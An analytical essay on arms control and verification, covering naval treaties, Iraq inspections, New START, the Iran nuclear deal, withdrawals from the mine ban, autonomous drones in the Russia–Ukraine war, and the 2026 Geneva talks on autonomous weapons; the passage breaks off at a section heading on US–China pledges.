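The Admiralty was right about numbers but too confident about guns. After the limits had lapsed, Japan built the battleship *Yamato* behind rope screens with 18-inch guns, which American intelligence long believed were 16-inch. During the treaty years, Japan had also built heavy cruisers that each exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by about a thousand tons. Foreign navies did not establish this at the time, though the extra tonnage could hardly have decided a war.

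Japan's reasons for staying in the Washington treaty weakened. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships, and many Japanese officers saw its terms as a humiliation. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. Japan then seized Manchuria in 1931, and a government with plans for a larger empire in China had less use for a fleet that could only defend home waters. It demanded equal limits, which the United States and Britain refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

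Japan, the weaker side, therefore left first, openly and in peacetime, giving up a ratio that its navy hated. The long notice protected the stronger side well. The United States laid down its first new battleship, the *North Carolina*, in October 1937, eight days before Japan laid down the *Yamato*. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70%, far more than Japan could match.

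### Iraq and the inspectors

Iraq accepted limits on its weapons after losing a war. In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council promised to lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports once inspectors had confirmed that Iraq had done so.

Iraq cheated from the start by hiding its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear one. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many weapons, so it could not later prove to inspectors what it had destroyed. The Iraq Survey Group concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had no such weapons left and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although Saddam planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

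Coe and Vaynman draw on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz to explain why Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had little left to hide. Almost all the confrontations concerned Saddam's palaces or the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work but also guarded his life. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

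A common rival explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had such weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject it for lack of evidence, but Saddam told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran learning Iraq's weaknesses than about American punishment for keeping inspectors out. He may have been justifying himself, but if he was telling the truth, the trade-off was real and Coe and Vaynman were mistaken only about which enemy he feared, or missed that he feared two.

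The inspectors in Iraq detected more than Coe and Vaynman give them credit for. American intelligence had missed much of the nuclear programme before 1991, and inspectors uncovered it within months of arriving. The biological programme took four years to uncover. Inspectors traced large imports of the material used to grow bacteria, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. Coe and Vaynman say that the programme came to light only because Saddam's son-in-law defected, but he defected in August, a month after that admission. His defection then led Iraq to admit that it had put the agents into bombs and missiles.

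It is hard to say which side abandoned the bargain first. Iraq broke its obligations in 1991. But in March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had disarmed, which removed most of Iraq's reward for complying. Iraq stopped cooperating in stages during 1998. The inspectors left that December, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included units that protected Saddam.

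Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, when it faced an invasion. They entered presidential palaces, carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months and found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. They also supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003.

Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have opened up fully and the war would not have happened. The last months before the invasion make this doubtful, since by then inspectors had far better access and Washington did not want to wait for them to finish. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a monitor may miss a real breach but never sees one that is not there, which is the mistake the United States made in 2003. They note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much,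 but that a high rate makes deals harder to sustain, because a state that complies may suffer anyway.

### New START and the war in Ukraine

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* adds that the treaty allowed 18 inspections a year. In one type of inspection, inspectors visited a missile or submarine base, heard how many warheads each missile carried, chose one missile and counted its warheads. Covers hid the design of the warheads, so the inspectors could check the number but learn little else.

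The two sides agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Russia matched the United States in nuclear weapons but was much weaker in other ways, and it had lost a lot of captured Ukrainian territory the previous autumn.

Putin's explanation was close to Coe and Vaynman's argument. He said it was absurd to let Americans inspect Russian defence sites while the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones. He may have meant it, since Ukrainian drones had hit the bomber base at Engels in December 2022. But he also wanted to use the inspections as leverage. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would resume them only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and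 France into arms control talks.

Russia promised to stay within New START's numerical limits. Washington could see at once that inspections had stopped, but without them it was harder to check whether Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department expresses high confidence that Russia did not exceed the limits by much in 2024, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The department did not consider this possible excess a threat to national security.

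| What the treaty required | Russia from February 2023 | United States from February 2023 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1,550 deployed warheads | Promised to comply, perhaps slightly over in 2024 | Complied | Russia says it will comply as long as the United States does, and Washington has promised nothing |
| Inspections | Refused, as it had since 2022 | Refused Russian inspectors in response | None |
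| Figures on forces every six months | Stopped | Stopped in March 2023 | None |
| Notice of changes to missiles and launchers | Stopped | Stopped in June 2023 | None |
| Notice of missile launches | Continued under a separate 1988 agreement | Continued under the same agreement | The 1988 agreement remains in force |

The United States retaliated in kind against Russia on data and inspections, but the Biden administration kept to the limits on weapons, as Breaking Defense (2026) reports. Neither side had much to gain from a small breach, since fifty extra warheads would hardly change the balance between two countries with 1,550 each. Coe and Vaynman argue more generally that a high limit needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the other side has none.

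New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered the previous September to keep its limits for another year, and Donald Trump called this a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally answered. American officials objected that the treaty left out Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons and did not cover China. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits only while the United States did. Asked about an informal deal to keep to the limits, the American official Christopher Yeaw replied, "I know of no such agreement," according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026).

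Restraint now depends on each side watching the other with satellites and spies. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, has warned that if the United States starts adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could add them faster.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces, sets no limits. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there are still no negotiations on a replacement.

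China's smaller arsenal makes a three-way deal with the United States and Russia harder. Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether the United States will cut 2,000 weapons (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). China would have to accept a permanently smaller force, as Japan did in 1922, or the two larger powers would have to cut their arsenals towards its level.

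### The Iran deal and its collapse

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme for ten to fifteen years. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations and far below the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of this material and had to shut down about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In exchange, the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions, which reopened Iran's oil trade and gave it access to tens of billions of dollars in frozen assets.

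These limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could enter the enrichment plants daily and used cameras and electronic seals to monitor them between visits. The agency also monitored uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret plant would have needed its own secret suppliers.

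Coe and Vaynman cite the deal as an example of their trade-off. Inspectors saw nearly everything at civilian plants but had no easy access to military bases, where they might have learned things useful for an air strike. But the agency could ask to visit any suspicious site, and if Iran objected, a commission of the parties could order it to let inspectors in within 24 days of the request, so Coe and Vaynman's statement that the deal included "no monitoring of military facilities" is too strong. Critics thought 24 days was long enough to clean up small experiments, but enriched uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove.

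The United States, the stronger side, was the first to leave the Iran nuclear deal. Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. The inspectors had detected no serious breach, so better monitoring would not have saved the deal.

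Iran stayed within the limits for another year, hoping that European governments could restore its trade. It then broke them in steps.

| Date | What Iran did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the limits on enrichment and stocks | The United States had ended its last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | European efforts to restore trade had failed |
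| January 2020 | Dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges | An American drone had killed General Qassem Soleimani |
| January 2021 | Enriched uranium to 20% | Assassins had killed Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist |
| February 2021 | Ended the extra inspections | Sanctions had stayed in place past a deadline set by Iran's parliament |
| April 2021 | Enriched uranium to 60% | Sabotage had cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant |
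| June 2022 | Removed 27 IAEA cameras | The agency's board had criticised Iran |

Iran announced most of these steps to put pressure on the other parties. It could not impose sanctions on the United States, so it retaliated by breaking the nuclear limits it had accepted. It could have reversed the early steps quickly, but its engineers would keep the knowledge they gained from the later ones. In 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

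On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, but it also ended inspections there. The day before the bombing began, Iran told the agency about a fourth plant, at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing started. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

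A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum to end it, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports, and the UN nuclear watchdog's director, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections were "going to happen". Iran still has not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025. By November the war had reached a stalemate, with rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz, according to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026).

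Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in Iran in the quarter before its November 2026 board meeting. At the meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

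Iran's defence illustrates the trade-off. It told the agency's members that the United States, which sits on the board, could use information from inspections to plan attacks. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran also cited an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Iran has a second motive, since uncertainty about its uranium may be one of its few remaining means of pressure.

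It is not publicly known whether inspections helped the attackers. The attackers did not need inspectors to find the main plants, because an Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002 and Western governments revealed Fordow in 2009. But another government deciding whether to admit inspectors will probably notice that the plants they visited are in ruins, while the one they never reached may have survived.

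### Where inspection worked

Intrusive inspections have succeeded between bitter rivals. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, many of them carried on trucks that were hard to track by satellite. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet officers moving freely through its own factories. Coe and Vaynman write that the solution was to give inspectors permanent access to a single missile factory and a sensor that could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones as they left, without revealing anything about the permitted missiles' design. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty.

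The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. Russia later tested and deployed a banned missile. The United States discovered this through its own intelligence, accused Russia publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. By then Russia had the missile in service, so detection came too late to stop it.

Allied inspectors also worked inside Germany after the First World War. The British and French thought this supervision had largely succeeded, and British officials worried about what they would miss once it ended. But Germany got around it by training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no access. Germany had accepted the inspections only because it had lost the war and could not refuse.

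South Africa had more choice. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and later let inspectors verify this by going wherever they asked. By then the Cold War was over, Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, and the white government was preparing to give up power. It had little reason to fear that anyone would use the inspectors' findings to plan an attack.

These successes don't refute Coe and Vaynman, who expect inspections to work when they expose little of military value. But the successes do show that a clever procedure or a political change can make a severe trade-off mild. This is a problem for the theory because outsiders can usually judge the trade-off's severity only from what officials say, and officials who dislike a deal have good reason to say that secrecy is essential. The Soviet leadership itself concluded in the 1980s that its generals opposed inspections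 mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

Vaynman gives politics more weight in her later book, *Enemies in Agreement*. She argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or domestic unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 fits this well, since Soviet objections to inspection faded soon afterwards.

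The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile governments will limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. It also argues that Washington tends to overlook breaches to save an agreement. Japan's 1934 decision to leave the Washington Naval Treaty supports the first claim. The second does not fit New START well, because the United States publicly declared Russia in breach and withheld its own data in response.

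The trade-off also explains why states fail to make deals better than it explains why deals end. Japan left the Washington agreement and the United States left the Iran agreement openly, at times when the other side could see well enough what was happening. They left because they no longer thought the agreements were worth keeping. Inspectors can warn a state that its rival is cheating, but they cannot make a new government value its predecessor's promise.

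With AI, rivals may struggle to reach a verifiable deal in the first place. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when inspectors cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology runs through much of the economy and the armed forces. Both are true of AI. To find out whether a computer cluster was training a targeting system, an inspector might have to look at everything else running on it, including a company's trade secrets and a government's intelligence work. Data centres are large and hard to hide, so a limit on their number or size would be easier to verify, more like the Washington treaty's limit on battleships.

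## Mines and autonomous drones in the Russia–Ukraine war

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put pressure on the ban on anti-personnel mines and on efforts to agree on a rule for autonomous weapons. Ukraine and most of Russia's other European neighbours had promised never to use the mines, while years of talks on autonomous weapons had produced no agreement. By late 2026, five of those neighbours had left the mine ban, Ukraine had declared it suspended, and the Russian and Ukrainian armies were both testing drones that choose their own targets.

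### Leaving the mine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans mines that explode when a person steps on or touches them. Its members promise never to use, make, store or transfer such mines "under any circumstances", so they may not use them even against an enemy that does. The convention does not ban mines built to stop vehicles or charges that a soldier sets off by remote control. The United States, China and Russia never joined, and Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale.

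| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | 2005 | Announced a suspension in July 2025 | Still a full member, according to states that objected |

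On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their soldiers should be free to use any weapon that might help defend the alliance's eastern edge. Finland followed two weeks later. All five countries said they would keep to the rest of the law of war. They also remain parties to an older protocol that allows anti-personnel mines but requires armies to mark, fence or guard most of the areas where they lay them.

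A member can leave the Ottawa Convention on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months are up, its withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends. This rule did not delay the five withdrawing states, which were at peace, but it kept Ukraine from leaving during the war. After President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a withdrawal decree on 29 June 2025, his government therefore told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not provide for. Zelensky argued that Russia had never joined and used mines with complete cynicism, and that defenders often had no substitute for them.

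Several members that support Ukraine in the war formally objected to the suspension. The legal case against it is that the drafters foresaw that a member at war might want to escape the ban, and wrote a clause to prevent this. If a member could suspend the ban instead, the clause would have no effect. The general law of treaties lets a state suspend an agreement after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, and the drafters of a weapons treaty presumably foresaw war. Ukraine's defenders can answer that nobody in 2005 foresaw an invasion by a neighbour that had promised to respect its borders.

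Ukraine's conduct probably changed before its legal position did. Human Rights Watch reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian rockets had scattered small anti-personnel mines around the city of Izium in 2022, while Russian troops held it. Ukraine said it would look into the report. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines, which the convention bars its members from accepting. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said Ukraine needed something to slow Russian forces down because they were now attacking with infantry on foot rather than with armoured vehicles. Russia, which is not a member of the convention, had been using anti-personnel mines since the first weeks of the invasion.

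Lithuania had already left another treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. It gave notice in September 2024 and ceased to be a member on 6 March 2025, becoming the first state to leave. Lithuania owned no cluster munitions, but it said it needed every means of defence against Russia, which uses cluster munitions and has never joined the convention. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland, the allies most likely to fight beside Lithuania, had not joined either.

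Dozens of governments expressed regret or concern over Lithuania's decision, and many did so again over the mine withdrawals. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that states write humanitarian treaties for the worst moments of a war, so it makes no sense to leave one because war looks more likely. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said that weakening the ban would make it easier for armies elsewhere to start using mines again. Civilians make up roughly nine in ten of the known casualties of mines and abandoned explosives each year, many of them harmed long after the fighting has ended.

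### Why Russia's neighbours left

The five countries that withdrew did so openly and in peacetime, as Japan did when it left the naval treaties in the 1930s, so defeat cannot explain their withdrawals. Ukraine is the only one of the six that could count as a losing side. In mid-2025 it was slowly losing ground and badly short of infantry, but it was not close to collapse.

All six gave Russia's absence from the treaty as a reason for their decisions. But Russia was also outside the treaty when they joined, and Finland and Poland joined four years after Russia had invaded Georgia. The difference was that they now thought a Russian attack was more likely. Suppose the freedom to lay mines is worth 100 to a country during an invasion, and the country would lose goodwill worth 2 a year by leaving the ban. If the chance of invasion is 1% a year, the freedom is worth only 1 a year and the country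 stays. If the chance rises to 5%, the freedom is worth 5 a year and the country leaves, even though Russia's legal position and the mines themselves are the same as before.

A Baltic state that gave up mines complied because it valued the norm and the opinion of other members, and because mines seemed to be of little use to it. Reciprocity played no part, since the state got nothing from Russia in return and could not threaten to take anything away.

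The clause on wartime withdrawal probably encouraged countries to leave early. It keeps a member in the treaty once fighting starts, so a government that thinks it might need mines has to leave while it is still at peace. The ban on storing mines has a similar effect, and it gave the countries that had obeyed the treaty most fully the strongest reason to leave early. Finland had destroyed about a million mines, so it could not have quickly broken the ban on using them if Russia had attacked. Ukraine could, because over three million of the some six million Soviet mines it had inherited were still waiting to be destroyed.

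Mines suit a country with a long border and few soldiers. They slow an attacker until reinforcements arrive, and the Ukrainian offensive of summer 2023 stalled largely in Russian minefields. But in that battle mines helped the stronger side, because it was defending. Much of their effect also came from anti-vehicle mines, which are legal. A 1996 ICRC study of 26 conflicts found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had made much difference to the outcome. The military case for the banned anti-personnel mines is therefore real but easy to exaggerate, and it is stronger against an army that attacks on foot.

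Supporters of the ban point out that almost all members stayed. About 160 states still belong, many of them poor and weakly armed, and a few countries joined while the five were leaving. This is good evidence that the withdrawals have not started a general collapse. It is weaker evidence of restraint between unequal enemies, because most members do not expect a much stronger neighbour to invade them. Before 2025, eight members of the convention had a land border with Russia. Five have left and Ukraine claims to have suspended it. The other two are Belarus, which is Russia's ally, and Norway, whose Arctic border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, compared with Finland's 1,340.

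A country can also break a treaty without leaving it. Thailand and Cambodia both belong to the mine ban treaty, and in 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, the much weaker side, of planting new mines along their disputed border. Cambodia denied it.

### From jamming to autonomy

No single date marks the breach of the other restraint, on drone autonomy, because autonomy has entered the war through a series of fixes for unreliable radio links. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. An enemy jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies until the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. Even without jamming, the link often fails in the last few seconds of a dive towards a vehicle, when the pilot most needs to see, because the drone may drop behind trees or buildings that block the signal.

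The first remedy for a lost link between pilot and drone is target lock. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into the vehicle, even if the link then fails. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it.

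A drone may lose its target behind a tree, so engineers train its software to recognize tanks and find the target again. Jammers also block satellite navigation, so engineers store images of the ground on the drone, which it compares with its camera's view to find its way. A drone with both abilities has most of what it needs to attack without a pilot. If engineers remove the step in which a person marks the target, the drone can attack the first thing that resembles a tank. They can then remove the antenna, which saves weight and leaves no radio link to jam.

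Both armies also avoid jamming by controlling some drones through a hair-thin glass fibre, often ten kilometres long or more, which carries the video and commands. The fibre is heavy and can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot for the whole flight. An army short of people therefore has reasons to want autonomy even where jamming is not a problem. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating on this battlefield within a few years. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that the incentives to deploy them will override human judgement about proportionate force and the safety of civilians.

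### What each army has done

By late 2026 target lock was becoming ordinary equipment, while selection by machine was still mostly at the testing stage.

Ukraine has standardised the first of these. In September 2026 Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology, and the defence ministry tested systems from seven manufacturers. According to První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026), each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away, and finish the attack without the pilot. Six of the seven systems passed and were recommended for purchase. Brave1 also said that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but without the starting figure it is hard to know how many hits that is.

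News coverage easily blurs the difference between locking onto a target and selecting one. The Ukrainian headline of Шподарева (2026), *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*, means "AI drones find and destroy targets by themselves", but the story covers these same trials of final guidance, in which a person still decided whether to attack.

The best-documented case of a machine selecting its target is a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian officials and drone experts think no pilot was involved. The drone was one of about six Molniyas, a cheap Russian type, flying as a group. They had cameras but no antennas, and they sent out no radio signals. They also carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers,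 which cost a few hundred dollars. One was not encrypted, so the experts could read its stored images of the terrain and its code, which they said showed the kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

In their reconstruction, a person made part of the decision. An operator apparently programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and the drone then picked out something to hit there, such as propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

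The evidence is good but comes from one side in the war. American reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The missing antenna proves only that nobody could have intervened after launch. The code is better evidence that the drone was left to select a target, but Russia could encrypt the code in future drones to hide it.

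Ukraine may have used autonomous drones first. A Ukrainian drone developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, told New Scientist about a test roughly two years earlier in which drones found and struck targets on their own after launch. The drones may have killed people, according to *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026). There is less evidence for his account than for the Zaporizhzhia case, where investigators had wreckage to examine.

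| When | Army | What the software did | Who chose the target | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | Ukrainian | Found and struck targets after launch | Machine | A developer's account |
| From May 2026 | Russian | Attacked sites in Zaporizhzhia | Person chose the site, machine the object | Ukrainian officials |
| 6 July 2026 | Russian | Struck a petrol station, killing three | Person chose the site, machine the object | Wreckage, code and lack of radio signals |
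| By July 2026 | Ukrainian | Selected targets in tests in occupied Crimea | Machine | The former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov |
| September 2026 | Ukrainian | Followed a moving target and finished the attack | Person | Official trials |

There were no reports of deaths from the tests in Crimea when Meduza wrote in August.

### The limits that remain

Ukraine's declared limit is that an operator decides when to switch on the autonomous mode, according to První zprávy. In Zaporizhzhia, the Russian limit seems to have been that a person chose a small area and the machine could select targets only within it.

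It is debatable whether that second limit leaves a human in control. Since the Cold War, cruise missiles have navigated by comparing the ground below them with stored pictures, and few people would call them autonomous when an officer has selected the target building. A drone that picks a tank of gas inside a petrol station is only slightly different. Setting the same drone to search a whole district would be very different, though it might only require changing a few numbers in its instructions. A treaty would have to specify how large an area a drone may search, for how long, and what it may look for.

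The test locations suggest that both armies were wary of killing their own soldiers, since they use many of the same vehicles and software could mistake one side's for the other's. Russia let drones select targets over a city it does not hold, and Ukraine did so in Crimea, far behind the Russian front line. In both places the drones were unlikely to hit their own side, but civilians were still at risk, as the deaths at the petrol station show.

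A limit based on fear of hitting one's own troops could weaken quickly in a defeat. After an army retreats, nearly every military vehicle on the ground it has left belongs to the enemy, so its drones are less likely to hit its own troops there. It could then widen the drones' search area in an afternoon. Nothing like this has happened in Ukraine so far, but neither army has collapsed since it acquired these systems, so their present caution does not show what they would do in a collapse.

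### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments had been negotiating over autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so any one state can block them. Russia and the United States did the most to block agreement. In September 2026 their representatives removed several safeguards from a draft text, according to a Washington Post report cited in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

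In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. According to Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, the mandate provided for 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft to be ready by the end of the talks. It did not specify what the protocol would ban. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's committees, then suggested a slower version, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

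On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on an instrument, Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained. A majority is enough to pass a resolution in New York, but it may not be enough to make progress in Geneva.

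Before the conference opened on 16 November, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that Washington and Moscow were both set to oppose binding negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). Delegates continued informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before.

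Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. The majority first gave up "protocol" and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the text at about 2 a.m., states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone, leaving only the plan to "elaborate" an instrument, due by 2028.

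Russia's delegation was less isolated than the vote in New York suggests. Two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, Stanciuc reports. France wanted a partly binding document. Several states that favoured a treaty softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed the result as a significant step forward, in a statement that Ziegler reproduces. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" while conceding that it could also be seen as falling short. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Activists quoted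 in the same story said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet in wide use, which gives diplomats a little time.

### Ukraine, China and the states in between

Ukraine and China were not among the five that voted against negotiations in October. Neither is a clear supporter of a strict ban.

China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, though not their development. In a 2022 paper it described unacceptable weapons as ones that are lethal, work without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn on their own in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon needs all of these features to qualify, hardly any army would want to build one, and China could sign a ban on these terms while giving up very little. The drone in Zaporizhzhia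 probably would not qualify, since a person gave it a destination and nobody has suggested that it was still learning.

Ukraine has more at stake in the talks than any other state, because it is the weaker side in a war where autonomous weapons might make up for a shortage of soldiers. In December 2024, 166 states in the UN General Assembly voted for consultations on autonomous weapons. Ukraine abstained, as did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Within nine months of the vote, those other four states had all given notice that they were leaving the mine ban.

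This suggests that military weakness alone does not make a state favour or oppose a rule. Most of the governments asking for a treaty have small armies and no prospect of leading in AI, and a ban would protect them from weapons they could not match. Weak states that expect a particular enemy to attack are more reluctant, and will not promise to give up a weapon unless that enemy does too. In this case, the enemy can veto the negotiations.

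The mine ban is a precedent for getting around the veto. In May 1996 the members of the same Geneva convention tightened the rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to write one, and they signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Løvold thinks that states serious about autonomous weapons will now also have to look outside the convention. They could probably agree on a much stricter text there, but Russia and the United States would stay away, and Russia's neighbours would face the same choice they have just faced over mines.

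Finland had to leave the mine ban before it could prepare to use mines, because a state that obeyed the treaty had none to lay. States might decide differently about a ban on letting machines select targets. They could obey it while keeping their drones and having the target-selection software ready, so they would have little reason to leave in peacetime.

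## The United States–China pledges on human control of military AI

In November 2026, American diplomats in Geneva resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in the same week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not take major military actions by itself. The two countries had promised in 2024 to keep nuclear decisions under human control, and in September 2026 they promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents. These promises matter more than most because China and the United States are the two leading AI powers and could fight a war over Taiwan. But the promises are short, and the two governments describe the latest one differently.

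### Lima, Washington and Shenzhen

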